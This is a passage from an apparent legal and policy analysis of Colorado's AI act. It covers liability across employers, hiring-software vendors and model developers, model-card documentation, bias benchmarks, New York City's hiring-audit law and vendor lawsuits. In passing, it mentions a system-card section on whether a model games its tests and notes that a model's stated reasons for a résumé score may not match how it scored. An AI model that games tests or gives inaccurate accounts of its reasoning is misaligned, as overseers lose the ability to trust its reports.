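The section also voids any clause that would protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions in using ADMT for consequential decisions. If a vendor's software discriminates, the vendor can't make the employer pay the vendor's share. Shook, Hardy & Bacon says the ban covers liability for violations of the act, but the text refers only to discrimination law, so a contract could still make one company cover another's penalty for a missing notice.

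An exception applies if the deployer put the developer's product to an unintended use and the developer complied with the act's documentation rules. This encourages developers to keep their documents in order. But those rules mostly don't apply to unintended uses, so a developer that owed no documents has presumably complied by default.

It is less clear whether liability caps remain enforceable, though they probably do. The act forbids terms that have the "effect" of holding a vendor harmless for discrimination losses, and a $30,000 cap on what an employer can recover from its vendor might do that when the loss is larger. But the act otherwise preserves commercial terms, and a cap between two companies doesn't limit what the vendor owes an applicant. The act also explicitly lets companies insure themselves against these losses.

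The ban may not reach the contract between a vendor and a model developer. It covers a contract for using ADMT in consequential decisions "or any other contract between a developer and deployer". A vendor that only sells software isn't a deployer, so its contract with the model developer is covered only if it is for using ADMT in consequential decisions. A contract that names résumé screening would probably qualify, but a general agreement for model access might not. The word "other" also suggests that the legislature was thinking only of contracts between developers and deployers.

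A vendor might also have to argue this outside Colorado's courts. Anthropic's terms require disputes with American customers to be arbitrated in San Francisco under California law. An arbitrator might still refuse to enforce the indemnity because it violates Colorado's public policy. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so it presumably also covers clauses in contracts signed before then.

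### One award, followed through three companies

Suppose several rejected applicants win $600,000 for discrimination by the Denver employer. All figures here are hypothetical and exclude legal costs. The employer pays its vendor $30,000 a year, and the vendor pays the model developer $100,000. The vendor's contract with the employer has the usual terms: the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, the vendor gives no indemnity for discrimination, and the employer gives an uncapped indemnity for claims about its use of the software. The vendor has given the model developer an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's agreement.

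If the applicants sue only the employer, it pays the full award. It can recover at most $30,000 from the vendor, and only if the vendor broke a promise. The vendor probably can't recover any of that from the model developer, which supplied the model "as is".

Now suppose the applicants sue all three companies, and the court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the employer, 40 per cent to the vendor and 10 per cent to the model developer, making their shares $300,000, $240,000 and $60,000. The table shows who finally pays.

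| Situation | Employer | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants sue only the employer; usual terms | $570,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| All three are liable; all indemnities valid | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Section 1707 voids both indemnities | $300,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Section 1707 voids only the employer's indemnity | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Section 1707 applies, but the model developer is not a statutory developer | $333,000 | $267,000 | $0 |

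When all the indemnities are valid, the vendor covers the model developer's $60,000 and passes it to the employer along with its own $240,000. Section 1707 stops the vendor from passing on its own share. The model developer pays only if it is a statutory developer and the ban also covers its contract with the vendor. The last row assumes the court divides the whole award between the employer and the vendor five to four, as before.

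The result changes if the employer misused the product. Suppose the vendor sold its software only for scheduling interviews, and the employer used it to reject people. The vendor would owe nothing under section 1707, and its indemnity would remain valid if the vendor had complied with the documentation rules. If the vendor had spent $50,000 defending itself, the employer could pay $650,000.

Dividing fault can also hurt the applicants. If the vendor is bankrupt and existing law doesn't provide for joint and several liability, the applicants could lose its $240,000 share. They might also have to add the vendor and model developer to the case to recover the full award. The act preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, but the applicants may not know which company supplied the model.

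A loss of $60,000 wouldn't persuade a frontier developer to retrain a model. If the same flaw led to a hundred similar awards, the developer's share would be $6 million, which could justify better testing. But avoiding contracts that mention hiring would be cheaper, because it would reduce both the developer's liability and its documentation duties. Customers have the opposite interest, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon advises them to define the AI activities clearly in their contracts with developers. An employer can probably get its vendor to name résumé screening, because that is what the vendor sells. The vendor will find it harder to get the same words into a model developer's standard terms.

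## Model cards and the documentation deployers need

A vendor that can't change a model developer's standard terms can still use what the developer publishes about the model. Model cards already contain some of the information that Colorado's act requires statutory developers to give deployers. They are much less helpful for predicting how a model will treat applicants in an employer's own hiring process, which is what the employer most needs to know. The clearest recent additions to model cards also fit EU law better than Colorado's.

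### Colorado's documentation list

Under section 6-1-1702 of the act, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, a statutory developer must make the following available to each deployer from 1 January 2027:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data that trained it, including personal data, to the extent known
- its known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which deployers shouldn't use it
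- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers.

The developer may protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for the notices. It must also notify the deployer within a reasonable time of material updates and of changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk controls. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them, so an email with a link would probably suffice. The developer must keep version identifiers, changelogs and copies of its notices for at least three years.

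An update can be material even if the vendor's own software stays the same, because the definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings. If the Denver vendor moves its résumé screener to a newer language model and should expect different scores, it must notify its customers. Routine maintenance doesn't count unless it materially affects the outputs or the intended use.

Most of the list covers only what the developer knows, and the act doesn't require any testing. Suppose two vendors sell résumé screeners that give lower scores to older applicants. The first vendor has tested for this and must disclose it as a known limitation. The second has never tested for it, so it has nothing to disclose. In August, the attorney general's office raised the idea of requiring developers to state that they had done no testing, which would reduce the second vendor's advantage.

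The act's definition of meaningful human review adds a harder requirement. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind an output, though this need not include the source code or the model's parameters. In an older scoring program, those factors might be years of experience and a forklift licence, each with a fixed weight. A language model doesn't score applicants from a fixed list like this. The vendor can ask the model why it gave the Denver applicant 61, but its explanation may be plausible and still not match how it arrived at the score.

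### Scoring the model cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable is the version for general use, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The table compares the card with Colorado's list, assuming that the Denver vendor builds on Fable 5.1 and that Anthropic counts as a developer under the statute.

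| Colorado's item | What the Fable 5.1 card provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and harmful uses | A link to the usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for hiring | Mostly met |
| Categories of training data | Public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data; no categories of personal data | Partly met |
| Known limitations | Detailed results on factual errors, honesty and misuse; no hiring or lending test in the bias section | Partly met |
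| Instructions for use, monitoring and review | Advice to add safety instructions in some sensitive areas; the usage policy covers human review | Partly met |
| Information for consumer notices | The model's name, version and developer | Partly met |
| Notice of updates | Comparisons with earlier models, but no direct notice to deployers | Partly met |

The vendor can fill some of these gaps itself. The consumer notice has to identify the hiring product, and the vendor knows the product's name and version. The vendor also knows what personal data it sends to the model, and it can write instructions for recruiters. Only the model's developer can fill the gap on training data. Anthropic's categories describe roughly where the data came from, but an employer can't tell from "private datasets" whether the model learned from medical records or past hiring decisions. Colorado's act doesn't specify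 how detailed the categories must be, so a developer could argue that a description this general is enough.

Some of the limitations described in the card would be useful for a vendor to know. Anthropic reports that, without reference material, Mythos 5.1 answers factual questions more often than its predecessor instead of declining, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A vendor might therefore avoid asking the model what it knows about an applicant's former employer. But the act requires documentation in a form reasonably understandable to a deployer, and few small employers would find this point in a document that is mostly about cyberattacks, biological weapons, alignment and technical benchmarks, with about seven pages on bias.

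Other developers' documents meet parts of Colorado's list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes its purpose as providing essential information, including known limitations, safety performance and ways of reducing risks. It also has more information on training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards, so it at least partly covers three of Colorado's items (uses, training data and limitations). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page gives a date for each card, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. A vendor could check the page for changes, but Colorado also requires direct notice.

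OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log. Two entries from 9 September, six days after publication, clarify how OpenAI tested the model's alignment and revise a section on whether the model games its tests. These entries track changes to the document, but a vendor needs to know when the model itself has changed in a way that affects applicants' scores. OpenAI could easily record those changes in the same format.

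Independent ratings suggest xAI has disclosed the least of the five companies. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, xAI scored 14 out of 100 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the company shared no information about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. xAI would therefore have failed Colorado's items on training data and limitations. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its 2024 level. These ratings cover Grok 3 and Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The companies' newer documents could be better or worse.

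Because Meta published Llama 4's parameters, a vendor can run its own copy, test it as often as it likes and keep using the same version, which documentation alone wouldn't allow. Meta can't change that copy without the vendor's knowledge, so the vendor controls when its customers need an update notice.

### What the developers' bias tests measure

Anthropic tested for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public test covering traits such as age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model must say which was forgetful. The first version of the question gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". The second version adds that the younger person couldn't remember some members' names, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old.

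The test measures accuracy on both versions and whether errors lean toward stereotypes (a positive bias score) or away from them (a negative score). Anthropic ran it on several models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company building a product usually gives a model.

| Model | Accuracy, no clue | Accuracy, with clue | Bias, no clue | Bias, with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
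| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |

Mythos 5.1 almost never guessed based on a stereotype when it had no evidence. When it did have evidence, it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" if the correct answer confirmed a stereotype. A vendor choosing between Claude models could reasonably count Sonnet 5's lower accuracy and its positive bias scores against it.

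But the model can get full marks on the test's ambiguous questions by declining to judge, while the Denver vendor's résumé-screening software requires a number for every applicant. The model has to weigh a career break against a missing certificate without an answer key. Someone could rank the applicants unfairly without ever endorsing a stereotype about who forgets names.

Developers also test for political bias. The Fable 5.1 card includes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political positions. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 treated both sides evenly in 98.3 per cent of cases, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a similar OpenAI evaluation with 500 prompts. Neither test measures how the model would score a job applicant's résumé.

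After reading the Fable 5.1 card, the Denver employer still wouldn't know whether the model gives the same score to résumés that differ only in the name, or whether it penalises career breaks and foreign qualifications. A bank wouldn't know whether a borrower's postcode affects the model's lending recommendation when income and debts are the same. Anthropic could run such tests and publish the results, which would help but couldn't establish how a particular hiring or lending product behaves.

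### From a general test to a hiring product

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. Software first extracts information from résumés and job descriptions, then converts it into numbers it can compare. It scores each applicant, either by measuring how similar the résumé is to the job description or by asking a language model for a recommendation. The scores produce a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision.

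Bias can enter at any of these stages. Punzi and colleagues note that extraction remains difficult because résumés vary so much in layout and phrasing. If the vendor's software misses work experience listed in an unfamiliar format, the model receives an incomplete résumé and gives it a low score. Testing the model alone would not catch this, since the model may have scored what it received fairly.

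The vendor's instructions also matter. The Fable 5.1 card has some direct evidence of how much a system prompt can change a model's behaviour, although the tests concern safety rather than hiring. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 per cent of the time (±14 points) without a system prompt and 94 per cent of the time (±7 points) in Anthropic's own app, which has one. In the equivalent child-safety test, the rate rose from 84 to 100 per cent, but in a test on elections it fell slightly, from 90 to 88 per cent. A vendor couldn't have predicted the second figure in each pair from the first. An instruction to "prioritise candidates who will fit our culture" might have a large effect or no effect on how the model treats older applicants.

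The employer's cut-off can matter just as much. Suppose 400 people apply in Denver, half under 40 and half over. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the younger group averages 60 and the older group 58. A two-point difference on a 100-point scale would look negligible in a model card.

If the recruiter reads the top thirty applications, the cut-off is about 73.5, and roughly eighteen of the thirty come from the younger group and twelve from the older. Older applicants are therefore two-thirds as likely as younger ones to have a person read their applications. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. If the recruiter uses the same model and scores but reads the top 200, the cut-off falls to 59, about 108 younger and 92 older applicants pass, and the ratio rises to 85 per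 cent.

A small gap between the groups' average scores matters more when an employer is very selective, because it affects the top of the distribution more than the middle. The wording of the vendor's instructions can also change the outcome. If the vendor rewrote them and the gap shrank to half a point, the top thirty would include about sixteen younger and fourteen older applicants. A frontier developer testing its model before release knows neither the instructions nor the cut-off. It might also test with different résumés, and a model that treats software engineers evenly might not do so for warehouse staff.

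General tests still have some use. A model that scored identical résumés ten points apart under different names would be a poor choice for almost any hiring product. A test that vendors could repeat with their own instructions, résumés and cut-offs would be more useful than a single published score, but the developer would have to release the test's code and prompts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

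Test results also go out of date. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, point out that model providers change parameters, safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change their own prompts and data sources. The system someone inspects may not be the one running a week later. Colorado's update notices could therefore be the most valuable part of its documentation rules, because a vendor or employer would learn from them when to repeat its tests. It is hard to say how much documentation helps in practice, since Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

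### Trends in the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index is a rough check on whether developers disclosed more while Colorado's first act was pending. Its 2025 edition scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues report an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history.

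The 2024 edition came out in May 2024, the month Governor Polis signed Colorado's first act, and the 2025 edition followed in December 2025. Throughout that period, companies expected the act's documentation duties to start in 2026. If they had been preparing public documents for it on a large scale, disclosure should have risen.

However, the fall in scores overstates how much disclosure declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators that year and raised the standard for several of them. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent a year earlier to 30 per cent. A few disclosures did disappear. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025, even though its overall score that year was among the three highest.

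Thirty-six of the indicators concern what happens after a model's release. Several resemble items on Colorado's list, such as whether a company discloses permitted and prohibited uses, documentation for responsible use, and safeguards for businesses and outside developers that use its model. The Index counts change logs and version policies among its indicators on the model itself. But the post-release indicators also cover government contracts, bug bounties and whistleblower protection, so a company could improve its score on them without helping employers. No indicator specifically covers how a model treats people in hiring or lending.

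The three highest scorers in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which supports the idea that customers can get developers to disclose more. According to Stanford CRFM, the four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build their models. Business customers may ask more questions, or be more willing to pay for answers.

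But four companies are too few to establish this, and the fourth, Amazon, scored near the average. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that put more effort into the Index scored considerably higher. The frontier developers that supply much of the market, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI similarly attributes the differences mainly to each company's own priorities. A strong legal or commercial incentive to document models for deployers would probably have made the companies' scores more alike.

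### Colorado, the EU and other causes

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019, before any of these laws existed and five years before Colorado's first act, so only changes to the cards' content could show that act's influence. Several other laws, including California's law on training-data disclosure, push developers toward similar changes.

The EU AI Act is the strongest rival explanation. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation covering the model's intended tasks, how the provider distributes it, and the type and origin of its training data. Google expanded its Gemini 3 Pro card on exactly these subjects in November 2025, three months after the EU duty began. Colorado's 2024 act also required documentation of intended uses and training data, but it didn't specifically cover how a developer distributes a model. Google DeepMind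 wrote in the card that its reason was to help developers build more robust and responsible products on the model. That fits the EU's focus on companies like the Denver vendor, although ordinary customer demand could also explain the change.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the Gemma 4 models and names Google Ireland as the provider. It almost certainly exists because the EU act requires model providers to publish such a summary. An employer in Denver can also read it, and might learn more about the training data from it than from anything Colorado requires.

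Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. The code may have caused some of this difference, but companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

EU law is better designed than Colorado's to get information to a vendor, because it entitles the vendor itself to documentation. The vendor then has its own duties toward the employer. Punzi and colleagues still expect gaps. They worked with software and compliance staff at a bank to turn the EU's rules for high-risk systems into questions that a maker of recruitment software should be able to answer, about matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. They conclude that a company using someone else's model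 may struggle to get the technical evidence it needs, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. They identify likely problems but don't measure how often they occur. If the EU's more detailed duties leave such gaps, Colorado's are unlikely to close them.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card describes a compliance framework for "applicable regimes, including" California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, both of which deal with model developers directly. The passage doesn't mention Colorado's act or any other state law on deployers. The word "including" suggests the list may not be complete, but the framework covers systemic risks, which have little to do with résumé screening.

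Anthropic's next release provides a small test of whether Colorado's approaching start date has made a difference. The company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), less than eight weeks before the act's duties begin. To prepare its public documents for Colorado's deployers, Anthropic could have added categories of personal data to the new card's description of training. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones.

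Anthropic may believe the act doesn't apply to its general-purpose models. It could also comply without changing a public model card, because Colorado lets developers give their documentation to deployers privately. An information pack for business customers could require a login or a confidentiality agreement, so neither a rejected applicant nor the Transparency Index would find it.

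## Compliance, enforcement and lawsuits so far

Colorado's act has no enforcement record yet, so the best evidence of how companies respond to a rule on deployers comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers have found few of the bias audits it requires. Some vendors published audits even though the law does not require them to, which suggests that the pressure on deployers extended to their vendors. There is no sign that it reached the companies that train general-purpose models. Vendors have also been sued over automated decisions, mostly under laws that are decades old.

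### How the bias audit works

Before using a covered hiring tool, a New York City employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

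An impact ratio of 0.8 exactly meets the four-fifths rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing the figure, though a rejected applicant might then use it in a discrimination suit.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can make a tool look fairer than it is in an employer's hiring process. If the two groups in the earlier example of 400 Denver applicants were men and women instead of younger and older people, the audit would report the 0.85 ratio for the top half, not the 0.67 ratio among the thirty whose applications the recruiter reads. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

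Auditors often don't know applicants' sex or race either. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants. They worked out how far the gaps could move each ratio. If x applicants didn't give the information, a group's true selection rate lies between these two values:

- selected ÷ (known applicants + x), if everyone missing belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all
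- (selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x), if everyone missing belonged to the group and the tool selected them all.

Suppose another 20 people in the first example had applied without giving their sex. If the men's selection rate stayed the same, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. By this method, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group. If they resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28 per cent.

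### Few audits, and several possible reasons

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent those that hire warehouse staff. The students also didn't apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

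Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so Wright and colleagues reject the inference that most were breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a résumé score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each, but not if the employer uses the same software and weighs all three equally. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, likewise notes that employers fall outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

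An employer with nothing on its careers page may be breaking the law or may fall outside it, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that complied, but they can't calculate what share of covered employers did.

There is some evidence that employers really considered themselves exempt. When Consumer Reports contacted employers for the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers avoided the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. When employers avoid the tools, deployers' behavior changes and vendors lose some sales, but neither vendors nor model developers gain a reason to test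 a model.

Other evidence suggests that some covered employers withheld their audits. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit could be rational. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win much more. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the students' collection were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have withheld them, although good tools would produce the same pattern. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began and didn't answer the researchers' questions about it.

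The larger collection of audits that Gerchick and colleagues assembled looks less favourable to the tools. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. The two findings are compatible because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53 per cent.

Many employers can therefore fairly argue that the law is too narrow to cover them. That narrowness also limits the law's effect on vendors and model developers, because an employer that has arranged its hiring to stay outside the law has no more reason to question its vendor than one that ignores the law.

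### Whose products the auditors tested

The early audits were hard to find. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding five companies' results. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Eleven auditors examined products from 22 vendors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced a fifth of the reports, and BABL AI 16 per cent.

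Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for obtaining an audit, but vendors have a commercial reason to supply one. A vendor can arrange one audit and show it to every customer, which is cheaper than having each customer arrange its own. Within a month of the law's start date, Wright and colleagues had found audit reports from 14 employers and from five software vendors that the law doesn't cover. The vendors' reports are the clearest evidence that the law affected anyone upstream of the deployer.

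The city's rules make sharing audits easier by letting auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found what seem to be the same underlying results in reports on HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted. But an employer's audit may contain little or no data from its own hiring. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't show how the product treats anyone. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law.

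The products named in these audits include Eightfold's matching model, RippleMatch's fit score and HackerRank's plagiarism detector. None of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues cite covers a frontier developer's general-purpose model. Some of the products may have run on one, but the auditor could calculate the ratios without knowing whether they did.

The reports also lacked details that would help trace a result to a model. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits or the date of the tool's first use in 86 per cent. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed between 2023 and 2024 because the product had changed. A reader probably wouldn't have known if a vendor had replaced the product's underlying model between audits.

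A more demanding audit might have put more pressure on model developers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually can't inspect a vendor's training data or internal systems. If the law had required that inspection, employers would have had to demand access from vendors, and vendors using someone else's model would have had to ask its developer. But Wright and colleagues also note that the city can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not developers based elsewhere, so it couldn't have made them cooperate.

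### The city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the law's first two years found that many complaints would not have reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

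Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add an important detail about those 32 companies. They came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply and leaving out those that had posted nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

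The department replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, although an applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller thinks it does.

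Enforcement may become stricter under the city's new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

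Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to ask their vendors for audits, but the audits would still require nothing from model developers. Fisher Phillips describes proposed New York State laws that would have gone further by letting applicants sue the developers and vendors of hiring tools.

### Lawsuits against vendors

The best-known case about a vendor's responsibility for hiring decisions is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.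 Because Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, the court had to decide whether discrimination law covers a vendor.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given its software the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. It distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own criteria, such as a spreadsheet a recruiter uses to filter a list. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed, on a preliminary basis, as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

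In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country. The June ruling did not establish that the software discriminated or require Workday to change anything.

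Two job applicants sued Eightfold on a different theory in January 2026. They argue that its profiles and scores are consumer reports, like background checks, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. If they are right, applicants must be able to see the reports and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the claims. The applicants don't have to prove bias, so a favourable impact ratio would not be a defence. Auditors examined Eightfold's matching model under Local Law 144 in 2023 and 2024, but those audits didn't cover whether applicants can see the information the software uses about them.

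State attorneys general have also used older laws in two cases, both of which ended in settlements. The Massachusetts attorney general accused Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, of using an underwriting model that considered the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals generative AI software that summarises patients' conditions. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

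| Case | Defendant's place in the chain | Main law | Outcome | Change ordered, agreed or sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* (2023) | Vendor | Federal discrimination laws; California employment law | Claims proceeding in June 2026 | None ordered by the June ruling |
| Applicants against Eightfold (2026) | Vendor | Fair Credit Reporting Act; California equivalent | Eightfold denies the claims | Applicants want access to reports and a way to dispute them |
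| Massachusetts and Earnest (2025) | Deployer with its own underwriting models | State consumer protection law; fair-lending law | $2.5 million settlement | Testing, written policies and reports to the state |
| Texas and Pieces (2024) | Vendor | Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Settlement without a fine | Explanation of accuracy figures; documentation for customers |

The two settlements resemble parts of Colorado's AI laws. Earnest agreed to the kind of testing and governance that Colorado required in 2024 and then repealed. Pieces agreed to tell customers about its products' training data, intended uses and known limitations, much of which appears on Colorado's current documentation list. Both states got these commitments without an AI statute, though each settlement binds only one company. The Pieces case is only indirect evidence about rules on consequential decisions, because it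 concerned accuracy claims and not a decision about anyone's access to care.

### Why the suits stop at the vendor

None of these four cases names a frontier developer as a defendant. Regulators may have questioned a model's supplier over a hiring or lending decision, since investigations are often confidential. But plaintiffs have reasons to sue the software vendor rather than the model developer. A rejected applicant can often identify the hiring software from the application page but usually can't tell which model it uses. The vendor also designed the product for hiring, which makes its responsibility easier to argue. Suits over a developer's own chatbot raise different questions because the developer deals directly with the user.

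The theory in *Mobley* would be harder to use against a model developer. The Denver employer handed the screening to the vendor's software and may not know whose model produces the scores. The developer would argue that it had agreed to return text in response to instructions and had never agreed to choose applicants. It could also point to a use policy that requires a person to review hiring decisions.

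An applicant could reply that the model does the most important part of the screening. A spreadsheet filter applies a rule that a recruiter chose, such as three years' experience. When a language model scores a résumé, it may be that nobody at the employer or the vendor decided how much a career break should count, so the model is closer to the decision than the spreadsheet is. The developer's stronger argument is that the employer delegated nothing to it. A court that bases agency on delegation would probably find that persuasive unless the developer had helped to design the hiring product.

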